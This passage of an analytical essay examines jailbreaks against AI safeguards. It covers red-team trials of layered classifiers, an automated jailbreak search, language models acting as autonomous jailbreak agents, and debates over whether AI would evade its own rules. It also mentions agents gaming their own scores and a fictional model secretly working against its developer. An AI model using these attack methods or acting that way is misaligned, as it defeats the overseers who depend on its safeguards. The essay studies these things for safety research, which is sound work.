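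Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. One odd prompt is weak evidence of an attack, but thousands of similar blocked prompts look like a search for a jailbreak. A company that monitors traffic for such patterns can ban the accounts behind them. To make this possible, Anthropic keeps all customer data from Claude Fable 5 for 30 days, a policy that the company admits hurts it with customers.

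A rough formula for the cost of finding a jailbreak is

cost = D + N × (c + f × a / k).

D is the cost of developing the attack, N is the number of queries the search takes, and c is the price of each query. The company flags a share f of the queries as suspicious and bans an account after k flags, and each new account costs the attacker a. Better classifiers mainly raise D and N. Bans add an average of f × a / k to the price of each query, so they add the most to the attacker's total cost when the search needs many queries.

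### Blocking weapons questions but not chemistry homework

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented layered defenses. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what users may and may not ask about. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model with no safety training then wrote example requests and replies for each category. The researchers translated and reworded the examples, disguised some with known jailbreak techniques, and trained two classifiers on the results. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and the other scores the reply after every token and can stop it partway through.

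For the first trial, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet while it was protected by these classifiers, and about 183 actively took part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten of its test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The testers knew how the system worked, and for most of the trial they could resubmit once after learning which answers had counted. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the testers spent about 4,720 hours on the trial, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

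None of the 113 reports had answers to all ten questions, though nine had answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model would give, no tester got answers to more than six questions, even across all of that tester's reports.

The most successful testers mainly exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long replies that mentioned enough of the points on the grader's list. The testers were paid for a proxy score, so this was reward hacking by people. Sharma and colleagues later ran a sample of the testers' prompts on a model with no safety training, and only about 16% counted as successes, probably because many no longer asked the original question. Refusal training reduced that to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

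One report did seem to answer every question, but it had benefited from an error in the software around the output classifier. The error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply.

A bigger problem with the trial is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Nobody can jailbreak a system that refuses everything, so a very cautious system's good record is weak evidence of how well a usable system would hold up. Sharma and colleagues then built a version, covering chemical weapons, that refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model did without classifiers and added 23.7% to the cost of running it. The testers in the first trial did not attack this version.

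Anthropic also put a demo online and invited the public to attack it from February 3 to 10, 2025, The Decoder reported. According to an online summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, the demo withstood attacks for five days from 339 people, who made more than 300,000 attempts. Then four of them passed all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a true universal jailbreak.

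### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, attributed many of the remaining failures to classifiers that each checked only one side of the conversation. A reply can look innocent when read without the request. The researchers replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which checks the reply together with the request, and dropped the output classifier. This made the classifiers about 50% more expensive to run.

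To reduce the compute needed, a small classifier screened all the traffic first and passed only about a tenth of it to the accurate one. The small classifier couldn't refuse anything itself, so it could be oversensitive without annoying users. The final version also used a probe on the internal activity the model already produces as it writes. This version needed less than a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute and flagged only 0.05% of real traffic.

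| System | Share refused or flagged | Testing effort | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prototype | 44% of real traffic | About 4,720 hours | None |
| Older design, retested | 0.1% of a public set of chats | 695,000 queries | Four, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 0.1% of the same set | 226,000 queries | One, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage version | About 0.1% of the same set | 569,000 queries | None by paid testers, some by other experts |
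| Final version | 0.05% of real traffic | Over 1,700 hours | None |

The table makes the progress look somewhat cleaner than it was, because the results for the last two systems use a standard that is harder for attackers to meet. The four jailbreaks of the older design and the one of the exchange classifier got answers with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues reported only that no jailbreak got every question answered in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

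The counts are also small. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older design and two in the exchange classifier, counting only attacks that got answers to more than five of the eight questions. The exchange classifier had about half as many per query, but if the two systems were equally robust and testers found vulnerabilities at random, it would do at least this well about a quarter of the time.

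The final version's record gives a rough estimate of the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. If testers find one every m hours on average, the chance of finding none in 1,700 hours is e^(−1,700/m). This chance is below 5% when m is less than about 570, so the record suggests that testers like these would need an average of at least 570 hours per universal jailbreak. Different attackers might need far fewer. Paid testers had also failed to break the two-stage version, but experts outside the program broke it with substantial effort and automated tools.

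Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, using two disguises like those that had worked against the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. An attacker who needs reliable instructions would struggle with a model that is wrong half the time, but the gap between the two results suggests someone could find a disguise that does less damage.

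### Forty times the effort, for one kind of harm

UK AISI, which is independent of the companies, also found that universal jailbreaks had become harder to develop. The expert effort required rose about 40-fold, from ten minutes to over seven hours. The institute credited better safety training, real-time monitoring such as Constitutional Classifiers, and companies finding and fixing universal jailbreaks faster. It expected a novice to take far longer than its experts did.

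The 40-fold rise comes from comparing only two systems, on requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up still worked on other recent systems. Even on a well-defended model, the experts usually found it much easier to get answers about other kinds of harm, and some models answered certain harmful requests with no jailbreak at all. Companies often build a classifier for one subject, and a subject with few harmless uses is easier to block without upsetting legitimate users. The rise is better evidence of what a company can do when it tries hard than of how secure chatbots are in general.

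UK AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how often attacks from a public competition worked on them, and found that differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). More capable models may sometimes be easier to attack, for example if they understand a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't. But the weak relationship doesn't support the idea that each gain in capability makes a model harder to protect.

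### An automated attack for a few hundred dollars

A February 2026 result from the UK AI Security Institute supports the older argument much better. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described a fully automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for two deployed defenses, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. The search cost about $330 and took 660,000 queries against Anthropic's defense, and cost about $210 and took 800,000 queries against OpenAI's. Both companies confirmed that they knew of no earlier automated attack that had found universal jailbreaks for their classifiers without building on attacks found by people.

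The institute scored each answer by how many of the expected technical details it contained, using harmful biology questions that the search hadn't trained on. Against Anthropic's system, the average score rose from zero to 25.5%, and to 68% when the researchers added basic prompting strategies. Against OpenAI's classifier, the average score was 75.6%. With 50 attempts at each question, the best answers averaged 80.4% against Anthropic's system with the added prompting and 94.3% against OpenAI's classifier.

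Random search had failed entirely, even against basic classifiers. By contrast, random changes had been enough to get most requests past the leading models of 2024, when refusal training was the main obstacle. A weak search failed against classifiers and a stronger one succeeded against the same type of safeguard, as the older argument predicts.

The prices don't include most of the work. The institute spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The attack worked only against the classifiers, so the researchers added an ordinary jailbreak that people had found to get past the model's own refusals. They said this step was much easier than beating the classifiers. They also noted that Anthropic had designed its system to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets.

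The accounts used in the research were also exempt from bans, so the attack never had to get past that layer. In the cost formula, the queries against Anthropic's system cost about a twentieth of a cent each. If the company flagged half of them and banned an account after 100 flags, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts. At $20 per account, the search would cost about $66,000 instead of $330. These assumptions are invented, and someone with a supply of stolen accounts would pay less. But they show why bans can raise the cost of an attack more than a somewhat better classifier would when the attack needs hundreds of thousands of queries.

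The institute similarly concluded that improving classifiers might not be enough to stop the attack, because it is a general search method that attackers can run again after a patch. It recommended monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests. Anthropic and OpenAI had both developed specific countermeasures by the time the institute published.

### How much does a jailbreak have to unlock?

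Companies concentrate on universal jailbreaks because someone building a weapon would need many correct answers in a row, which are harder to get without one. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model in which an attacker without a universal jailbreak has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step, roughly what their best tester achieved. If the steps are independent, the attacker gets detailed answers to all the steps of a ten-step process only 0.6% of the time, and of a 20-step process about once in 27,000 attempts. Real steps aren't independent, and an attacker can retry the ones that fail, so these figures probably exaggerate the protection.

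The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 depended on this distinction. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, only to selected organizations working on cyber defense. It considered Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, so a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would have been serious. Testers hadn't found one, although UK AISI had made progress toward one in a brief first round of testing.

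The export order required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the government reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too. That is probably true, but it would justify the order only if the jailbreak gave adversaries something they couldn't get elsewhere.

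Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic had asked to review the report behind the order, gave more detail in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The Amazon researchers had used open-source code with known bugs and new code in which they had planted bugs. Fable 5 wouldn't review the code but would fix it, and the researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris argued that Anthropic couldn't prevent this without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

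Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that other models could do the same things, and that Fable 5 already refused so much routine work that security professionals had joked about it on launch day. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the exploit demonstration from the Amazon report.

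Kahn (2026), reporting for Fortune on Moussouris's review, still called the technique an easy jailbreak. The label is defensible, because the technique got through a request that fell inside the classifiers' safety margin. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and distinguishes it from universal jailbreaks and from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behavior. Anthropic said on June 30 that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far had been minor.

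The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after the Commerce Department reviewed the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also said government testers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But the 99% figure covers only the technique that Anthropic trained the classifier to stop, so it is little evidence of how the classifier would handle the nearest unblocked strategy. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, much as Moussouris had warned.

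Anthropic had made a similar tradeoff in biology, where it launched Fable 5 with almost all questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had rewritten the classifier's constitution by August, and the number of questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Most of the improvement was for everyday health and education questions. Fable 5 still wouldn't help with professional work in virology, toxicology or molecular design, because harmful and legitimate projects can involve the same steps. For instance, scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. A classifier can't reliably separate identical requests from people with different intentions, however accurately it identifies the biology involved.

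Anthropic said it had checked that the narrower classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but it didn't publish new red-teaming hours or success rates with the update. This makes it hard to tell how much of Fable 5's early resistance came from better detection and how much from refusing nearly everything on the subject.

Under the older argument, even a minor jailbreak counts as a gap in a safeguard. Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, and that recalling models over them would halt nearly all new releases. The company said it aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, so it accepts that safeguards leave gaps and tries to limit what an attacker gains from them.

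### What does a higher price show?

The increasing difficulty of jailbreaking does count against one version of the argument. If every blocked jailbreak had many similar alternatives that worked equally well, patching would hardly slow attackers down, as in Yudkowsky's story about the AI and the drugs. But on the best-defended subjects, experts went from using a known trick in minutes to spending most of a working day on a new one. Anthropic's classifiers also became harder to break while refusing far less ordinary traffic than the first prototype, so the extra security did not all come from blocking more. Patching has worked better than the idea of the nearest unblocked strategy alone would suggest.

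A supporter of the argument can reply that it was always about strong optimization, and that seven hours of an expert's time is not much. In cryptography, each extra bit in a well-designed key doubles the work of trying every possible key, while adding almost no work for the defender. A 40-fold increase in the attacker's effort is equivalent to adding only about five bits. Nobody has shown that chatbot developers can keep multiplying the attacker's work this easily, and so far each improvement has taken a lot of research.

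The automated attack supports this reply, since one advance in search technique succeeded where random search had failed. Someone who looked only at the failed random searches would have badly overestimated how secure the classifiers were. People could make the same mistake with the 1,700 hours of human testing, which show how well the final version resists those testers but not how well it would resist a search method that nobody has invented yet.

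This reply applies less easily to monitoring and bans, because they limit how many times an attacker can try. A cleverer search helps only if it succeeds before its visible failures lead to a ban. Attackers might manage that by practicing on a similar model they control, but jailbreaks don't transfer reliably between models. The February attack didn't test monitoring and bans, though they look like the most promising layer against a strong outside search.

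Delay can be valuable even if every safeguard eventually fails. UK AISI calls the time between a dangerous capability's appearance and its wide availability to malicious users an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use it to fix software, prepare for biological threats or write new rules. The buffer may be short. UK AISI cites estimates that models with public weights were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones, and anyone can strip the safeguards from models with public weights. Such a delay might satisfy a company trying to prevent misuse, but it is a much weaker answer to a claim about far stronger optimizers, which could overcome the same obstacles later.

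On balance, the record since 2025 makes it less likely that a modest search will always find a universal jailbreak, but more likely that a stronger search will beat a safeguard that has stopped weaker ones. A better test of the general claim that optimizers find loopholes in safeguards would be a well-funded automated attack on a complete layered defense, with bans in force and a refusal rate that ordinary users would accept. If several such attacks failed over a few years while search methods kept improving, that would be substantial evidence against the claim.

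## What changes when a language model does the attacking?

Most of the automated attacks described so far followed a procedure that people had written in advance. A language model can instead write a prompt, then use the target's reply to choose what to try next. This is closer to what the older arguments describe, an AI looking for a way around the rules.

### From test questions to whole conversations

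Researchers had language models attack other language models before ChatGPT came out. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write test questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, because paying people to write them limited their number and variety. They got questions from the model in several ways, from asking for them to training it with reinforcement learning. A classifier checked the chatbot's replies and found tens of thousands of offensive ones. The search relied mostly on generating many questions and filtering the replies.

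By 2025, a model could plan and carry out an attack by itself. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested four reasoning models as attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. They gave each attacker some general persuasion strategies and a harmful request to get a target model to answer. The attacker then talked to the target for ten turns with no human help, and the target couldn't see the attacker's reasoning. The researchers repeated this with 70 requests and nine targets.

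The study's headline success rate of 97% means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest possible harm score. If every pairing had an independent 9.4% chance of success on each request, at least one would succeed for 97% of requests, even though more than 90% of the conversations would fail.

Success varied widely by attacker and by target. For 90% of the requests, DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring harmful answer from at least one target. Grok 3 Mini did so for 87% and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71%. Qwen3 235B did so for only 13%, because it often revealed its strategy to the target or started trying to prevent the jailbreak. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave at least one attacker a top-scoring answer for 90% of the requests, GPT-4o for 61%, and Claude 4 Sonnet for under 3%.

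The requests rarely worked without an attacker. When Hagendorff and colleagues sent them directly, no target gave top-scoring answers to more than three of the 70. They also tried DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, as an attacker on a sample of the requests. Only four of the 900 replies it received got the top score, and the researchers concluded that reasoning was essential. One weak attacker is thin evidence for that. Other researchers have often succeeded with attackers that don't reason, by running them inside a program that grades each attempt and prompts the attacker to try again. Reasoning probably replaces part of that program, which makes an attack easier to set up.

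A simple defense seemed to work well. The researchers added a fixed safety reminder to every message the target received, and only five of DeepSeek-R1's 900 messages got a top-scoring answer. But they didn't develop a new attack to get around the reminder. Many of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked this good until someone designed an attack for them.

### Letting agents write the attack program

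An AI can also do the job of the researcher who designs attacks. The AI agents in *Claudini* wrote programs that search for jailbreaks, rather than writing the jailbreaks themselves. They tested the programs, read the results and tried again, for about 100 rounds.

Some of these programs worked on models that the agents had never seen. The agents developed one set on three small models, trying to make each one produce a random string of tokens. The researchers then used the programs for prompt injection against a much larger model that Meta had trained to resist it. The best programs succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best existing algorithm succeeded on 82%, even after standard optimization software had tuned its settings.

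All of these programs need access to the target's weights, so they don't directly threaten a model whose weights are private. They do make it easier to test a defense properly. The researchers argue that nobody should believe a new defense works until it has survived this kind of attack. That standard is reasonable now that agents can do much of the work, though they still needed some supervision, partly because they sometimes gamed their own scores.

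Neither study found much originality. Hagendorff and colleagues reported that their attackers mostly used the persuasion strategies in their instructions, and the few new ideas in *Claudini* were mainly ways to restart a stuck search. The optimizers in the older arguments are more inventive and find options their designers never imagined. But recombining known ideas was enough to beat the best human-designed algorithms, so an attacker may not need much originality to defeat current safeguards.

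### What happens when the target is more capable?

If better models make better attackers, each new generation should be more dangerous to existing safeguards. But more capable models might also be better at recognizing a trick when they are the targets. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* by testing more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets.

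The researchers used 22 attackers and 29 targets, ranging from models with under a billion parameters to leading commercial systems. They measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from physics to law. The attackers all had public weights, and the researchers first removed their trained refusals, since models with safety training typically decline to help with jailbreaks. They gave every target the same safety instructions, and few targets then answered harmful requests made without a jailbreak.

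The researchers tested each pair with four kinds of attack that imitate human red-teamers. In three of them (PAIR, TAP and PAP), the attacker tries to get an answer with a single message, while in Crescendo it works up to the request over a conversation. The attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and a request counted as answered if any attempt worked. For each pair, the researchers kept the result from the most successful kind of attack.

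Average success rose almost linearly with the attacker's MMLU-Pro score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. Scores on the test's social-science questions, including psychology, predicted success better than scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggested that good attackers may rely on persuasion and an understanding of people. That is plausible, but capable models do well in nearly every subject, so it's hard to isolate one skill. Persuasion also can't explain every jailbreak, since the fake reasoning that Ye and colleagues put into prompts worked almost as well with absurd excuses as with sensible ones.

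The target's capability mattered too. The strongest attacker scored 62% on MMLU-Pro. As targets approached that score, the highest success rate anyone achieved against them declined gradually, and above it the rate fell quickly. Panfilov and colleagues therefore modeled success as a function of the capability gap, the difference in general ability between the attacker and the target:

log-odds of success = k × (log-odds of attacker's score − log-odds of target's score) + b.

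The log-odds of a proportion p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a score of 50% becomes 0 and a score of 90% becomes about 2.2. Converting the result back into a success rate gives an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat when one side is far ahead and steepest when the two are fairly close. The researchers fitted a separate curve to each target, and the median curve has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. On that curve, an attacker that scores 62% would succeed on about 68% of requests to a target that scores 40%, 31% of requests to an equally capable target, and 5% of requests to a target that scores 85%.

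The curve also predicted results for new models fairly well. Panfilov and colleagues fitted one to Qwen2.5, a family of open models, and it closely matched the success rates against commercial reasoning models from Google and OpenAI that they had left out of the fit. But the commercial models were all more capable than any of the attackers, so this tested only one end of the curve.

### Treating a person as a test score

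Panfilov and colleagues used the median curve to forecast how well human attackers would do against future models. They represented a human as an attacker with an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8% that never improves. Their formula gives these success rates:

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted human success rate |
|---|---|
| 62% | 89% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

If this is right, human red-teaming will gradually stop working, and developers will have to rely on AI to find the weaknesses in their models. The general direction is believable, because a target's understanding probably helps it notice some tricks, but the numbers are much less trustworthy.

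Panfilov and colleagues didn't fit the curve to any human attackers. Their strongest attacker scored 62%, so the forecast assumes that a person attacks like a language model far more capable than any attacker they tested. A multiple-choice test also seems a poor measure of someone's talent for jailbreaking, since the student who invented DAN didn't need to know much law or chemistry. People also learn as they go and can reuse a trick that worked on a different request. The researchers acknowledged that their four attacks don't capture this.

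The formula has another problem at the top of the scale. It treats a target whose score rises from 95% to 99% as about 15 times harder to jailbreak. But those four percentage points may depend partly on ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key, so they could have very little to do with how well the target resists an attack.

The forecast also holds the attacker fixed while the target improves, but someone attacking a future model can use another future model. If the gap in log-odds stays the same, the formula predicts the same success rate however capable both models become. Models with public weights have been only months behind the leading closed ones, so the gap an attacker faces may stay small. Better attack methods can also raise the success rate. TAP worked across larger capability gaps than the other three kinds of attack, and a future method might do better still.

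Specialized training could also break the link between general capability and skill at attacking. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated) describes attackers with only 1 billion parameters, trained with reinforcement learning to jailbreak much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues recognized this possibility but noted that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer targets.

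### Is it capability that protects a model?

Four of the 29 targets didn't fit the pattern. All three Llama 2 models and the smallest original Llama 3 model resisted far more capable attackers. Llama 2 is known for refusing even some harmless requests, and Llama 3's developers appear to have trained it on attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend. Panfilov and colleagues concluded that thorough safety training can protect a model even from much stronger attackers, although Llama 2's refusals suggest that this protection can make a model less useful.

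These exceptions make it harder to attribute the overall pattern to capability. The target's capability explained 83% of the variation in the highest success rate against each target, but only after Panfilov and colleagues left out these four models. UK AISI's figure was under 10%, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Panfilov and colleagues used a fixed set of AI attackers rather than entries from a public competition. Their targets also included very weak models, and a wide range of capability makes any trend easier to see.

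Capability and safety training also tend to increase together, because the companies with the best models can usually spend the most on protecting them. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an older Anthropic study, partly separated the two by having people attack four types of model, each in three sizes from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they got larger. The other three types, including a plain language model and one that was only instructed to be harmless, showed no such trend. Larger models may therefore benefit more from safety training, but size alone may not make them safer.

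UK AISI's experience also points to the effort developers put into defense. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, Xander Davies said that some people had expected smarter models to understand the situation well enough to stop giving harmful answers, but that this hadn't been the main source of improvement so far. On one model, his team needed about five hours to get answers about biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Neither the model's capability nor the attackers' differed between the two cases, so the capability gap can't explain the 30-fold difference. The developer had put more work into defending one subject. The results from Hagendorff and colleagues fit this, since Llama 3.1 70B was an older and less capable model than Gemini 2.5 Flash but gave top-scoring harmful answers to less than half as many requests.

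The capability gap probably matters, but less than differences in safety training. It seems to affect how much protection a given amount of training provides, but the amount and type of training vary enough between companies, and even between subjects, to outweigh that effect. A developer that waited for its models to become too smart to fool would be taking a considerable risk.

### A future without jailbreaks

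Some forecasters expect jailbreaks to disappear or nearly disappear. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes how a fictional company called OpenBrain might develop superhuman AI. OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini in July 2027, and outside testers find that with some extra training the model can give amateurs alarmingly good help with biological weapons. The danger is limited because the model is "extremely robust to jailbreaks" and runs only on the company's servers. A month later, OpenBrain tells the President that the jailbreaks of earlier models "have been hammered out".

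Panfilov and colleagues cited the scenario as a prediction that AI will become impossible to jailbreak, and objected that it offered no empirical evidence. That reading is slightly too strong, because "extremely robust" allows for an occasional failure and the company reassuring the President has an interest in sounding confident. Kokotajlo and colleagues also presented the story as one of many possible futures. Still, they evidently thought that by mid-2027 a company could release a model this dangerous and keep terrorists from getting much use out of it.

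The defenses of 2026 have moved some way in that direction, at least for biological weapons. Davies expected a longer contest. Over two years, each improvement by defenders had led his team to build more sophisticated attacks, and he thought developers were "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. The capability-gap curve supports the scenario only if the attackers are people or weaker models. In the scenario, the company keeps its strongest models inside the company, so outsiders might be at a disadvantage. The curve would support the scenario less if a rival released the weights of a model that was nearly as good.

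In *AI 2027*, the end of jailbreaks doesn't make anyone safe. OpenBrain also tells the President that its systems are fully obedient, but by September its newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company. Agent-4 learned its goals without any outsider's involvement, in training that rewarded success at difficult tasks and couldn't reliably tell honest answers from ones that only looked honest. The scenario is consistent with Arbital's point that stopping human attackers is a different problem from building an AI that doesn't want to get around its safeguards. Someone who holds this view could remain just as worried about the AI itself even if jailbreaks disappeared.

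### Able to attack, but not necessarily inclined to

AI attackers are good evidence for the older claims about search. They are optimizers, they find loopholes in safeguards, and more capable ones find more. Earlier experiments mostly varied the number of attempts, whereas Panfilov and colleagues varied the attacker's ability, which is closer to what worried Yudkowsky and Soares. The capability gap adds a condition that the older writers often took for granted, that the optimizer must be strong compared with whatever opposes it. Their arguments usually concerned an AI more capable than the people who wrote its rules, which corresponds to the part of the curve where attackers do best. Llama 2 shows that a well-guarded target can hold out even there, at least for 25 attempts.

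There is much weaker evidence that an AI will search for loopholes on its own initiative. In all of these studies, people chose the goal and told the model to pursue it. Panfilov and colleagues also had to train their attacker models on about 1,500 harmful examples to stop them from refusing. Attacks by models trained this way are almost no evidence of what the models would have done without that training.

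Hagendorff and colleagues didn't retrain their attackers, so their results are slightly more informative. Three of the four models generally followed instructions to jailbreak another system, which shows that their safety training didn't reliably cover this kind of request. After a success, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew, citing ethical concerns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash often thanked the target and stopped, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail. But Grok 3 Mini may have persisted simply because it followed its instructions more thoroughly, since a model that does whatever users ask would also attack when asked.

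These experiments weaken one possible objection to the older arguments, that AI systems might lack the skill or persistence to get around a safeguard. But evidence on whether they would try without instructions has to come from models that nobody asked to attack anything.

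## Is an outside attacker like an AI optimizing against its own objective?

In every attack described so far, someone was trying to get a model to do what it had learned not to do. In most of the older arguments, nobody is attacking the AI, and it finds loopholes while pursuing its own objective. Writers sometimes call this an AI optimizing against its own objective, though the AI is following the objective as written and violating only what the designers meant by it. Jailbreaks are evidence about such an AI only if its search for loopholes works like an attacker's, and some researchers think it doesn't.

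### The user does the searching

Quintin Pope disputed the comparison in 2023, in a reply to a podcast on which Yudkowsky had argued that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. Pope put the risk at around 5%. He agreed that a clever user could quickly get ChatGPT to break OpenAI's rules, but pointed out that ChatGPT wasn't trying to jailbreak itself. In normal conversations, it didn't steer users toward prompts that would let it misbehave.

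Pope thought this mattered because a high success rate doesn't last against an opponent. Attackers adapt to a security product that blocks 99% of new attacks, and it soon blocks almost none. But a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time will go on doing so. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to improve its score and doesn't adapt to defeat the developer's method. Pope expected developers to deal with most of the remaining 1% by, for example, training several models and having them check one another.

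This argument depends on what the 99% refers to. Pope meant 99% of attempts to train an AI, and an AI that came out with good values would have no reason to look for exceptions. But if a method instead teaches an AI to avoid 99% of the harmful ways to reach a goal and leaves the goal unchanged, an AI that picks the highest-scoring option may well pick one from the remaining 1%. One commenter on Pope's essay argued that gradient descent isn't hostile, but it searches a huge space of possible models for one that scores well, so people who choose the training data and the scoring rule have to think about what that search would find.

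Pope also argued that an AI doesn't have to withstand every possible input. Extreme pain, starvation or exhaustion can make a moral person act badly, but nobody concludes that moral people don't exist. He thought the important question was whether a person or an AI moves toward such situations or away from them. People go to great lengths to avoid torture, and an AI that knew about its own weaknesses could also take steps to protect itself. Pope thought developers would find it far easier to build such an AI than one with no weaknesses.

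He saw an early sign of this in ChatGPT and GPT-4, which both expressed a preference against jailbreaks. Those statements are weak evidence, since OpenAI had trained both models to talk like well-behaved assistants. The models' behavior in ordinary conversations is better evidence, and it mostly supports him. Lu and colleagues later found that models drifted out of their assistant character in long emotional conversations, but drifting is different from looking for a way out.

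Another commenter found the comparison with people less comforting, because people also behave badly in extreme situations, and those situations matter much more for a system that makes every important decision. This is a good reason to want a lower failure rate, but it doesn't show that the system would seek out the inputs that make it fail.

### Who controls a jailbroken model?

In another essay that year, about AI and the concentration of power, Pope argued that jailbreaks don't even show that AI is hard to control. Developers train a model to behave one way, users then write prompts that make it behave another way, and the model generally follows whichever method of control came last. Pope compared people who conclude from jailbreaks that AI models are inherently hard to control to a ping-pong spectator who concludes that the balls have an inherent tendency to turn around shortly after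 a player hits them.

Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, made the same argument in their essay "AI is easy to control", writing that "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method". The researcher Sam Marks said he didn't understand this line in a comment on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), a reply by Steven Byrnes. Marks agreed that the attacker had succeeded in aligning the model with the attacker's wishes, but he said the developer had still failed, because the developer wanted a model that would never say racist things, whatever input it received, and a little adversarial pressure was enough to make the model say them. Another commenter defended the line, arguing that people are still in control because a person has to carry out the jailbreak.

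The two sides mean different things by control. Jailbreaks are poor evidence that AI models will escape everyone's control, and may count slightly against it, because they show how readily a model follows instructions. But they are direct evidence that a company can't always enforce its own rules. MIRI's memo on jailbreaks was about what developers can control, so the ping-pong comparison doesn't refute it. The comparison also doesn't address worries about misuse, since a nerve agent recipe is just as dangerous when the model wrote it at a person's request.

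The comparison also fits the chatbots of 2023 better than the best-defended systems of 2026. When refusal training is the only safeguard, the user always acts last, because training ends before the user types anything. An output classifier lets the developer act last, because it checks the reply that the user's prompt produced. The user can still try to get a reply that the classifier will miss, but on some subjects this now takes far more work.

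### What changes when the AI has a goal

A third commenter accepted that ChatGPT had nothing to gain from a jailbreak but expected an AI agent with a lasting goal to be different. The safeguards will forbid some effective ways to reach the goal, so getting around the safeguards will be useful for almost any goal. If developers notice agents doing this, they will train them to stop. But that training also favors agents that get around the safeguards and hide it, and a smarter agent should be better at both.

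Suppose a developer has 100 versions of an agent, of which nine break a rule openly and one breaks it secretly. Discarding the nine reduces the share that break the rule from 10% to about 1% (one in 91), but the developer can't see the remaining violations. Whether training produces many secret rule-breakers depends on how hard it is to learn to hide compared with learning to obey. The argument doesn't settle that, and the commenter wasn't sure whether an agent would care more about its goal or about staying within its rules.

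Byrnes gives reasons to expect AI agents with strong goals. Some people who want something, such as to win a war or make a lot of money, will conclude that the best way to get it is to build an AI that wants it too. Others may think it's wrong to build only obedient AIs, or may just want to see what happens. If an AI wants an outcome more than it wants to obey, and is capable enough, Byrnes expects it to escape human control. He assumes for the sake of argument that there is an easy technical way to control AI, but doubts that everyone would use it.

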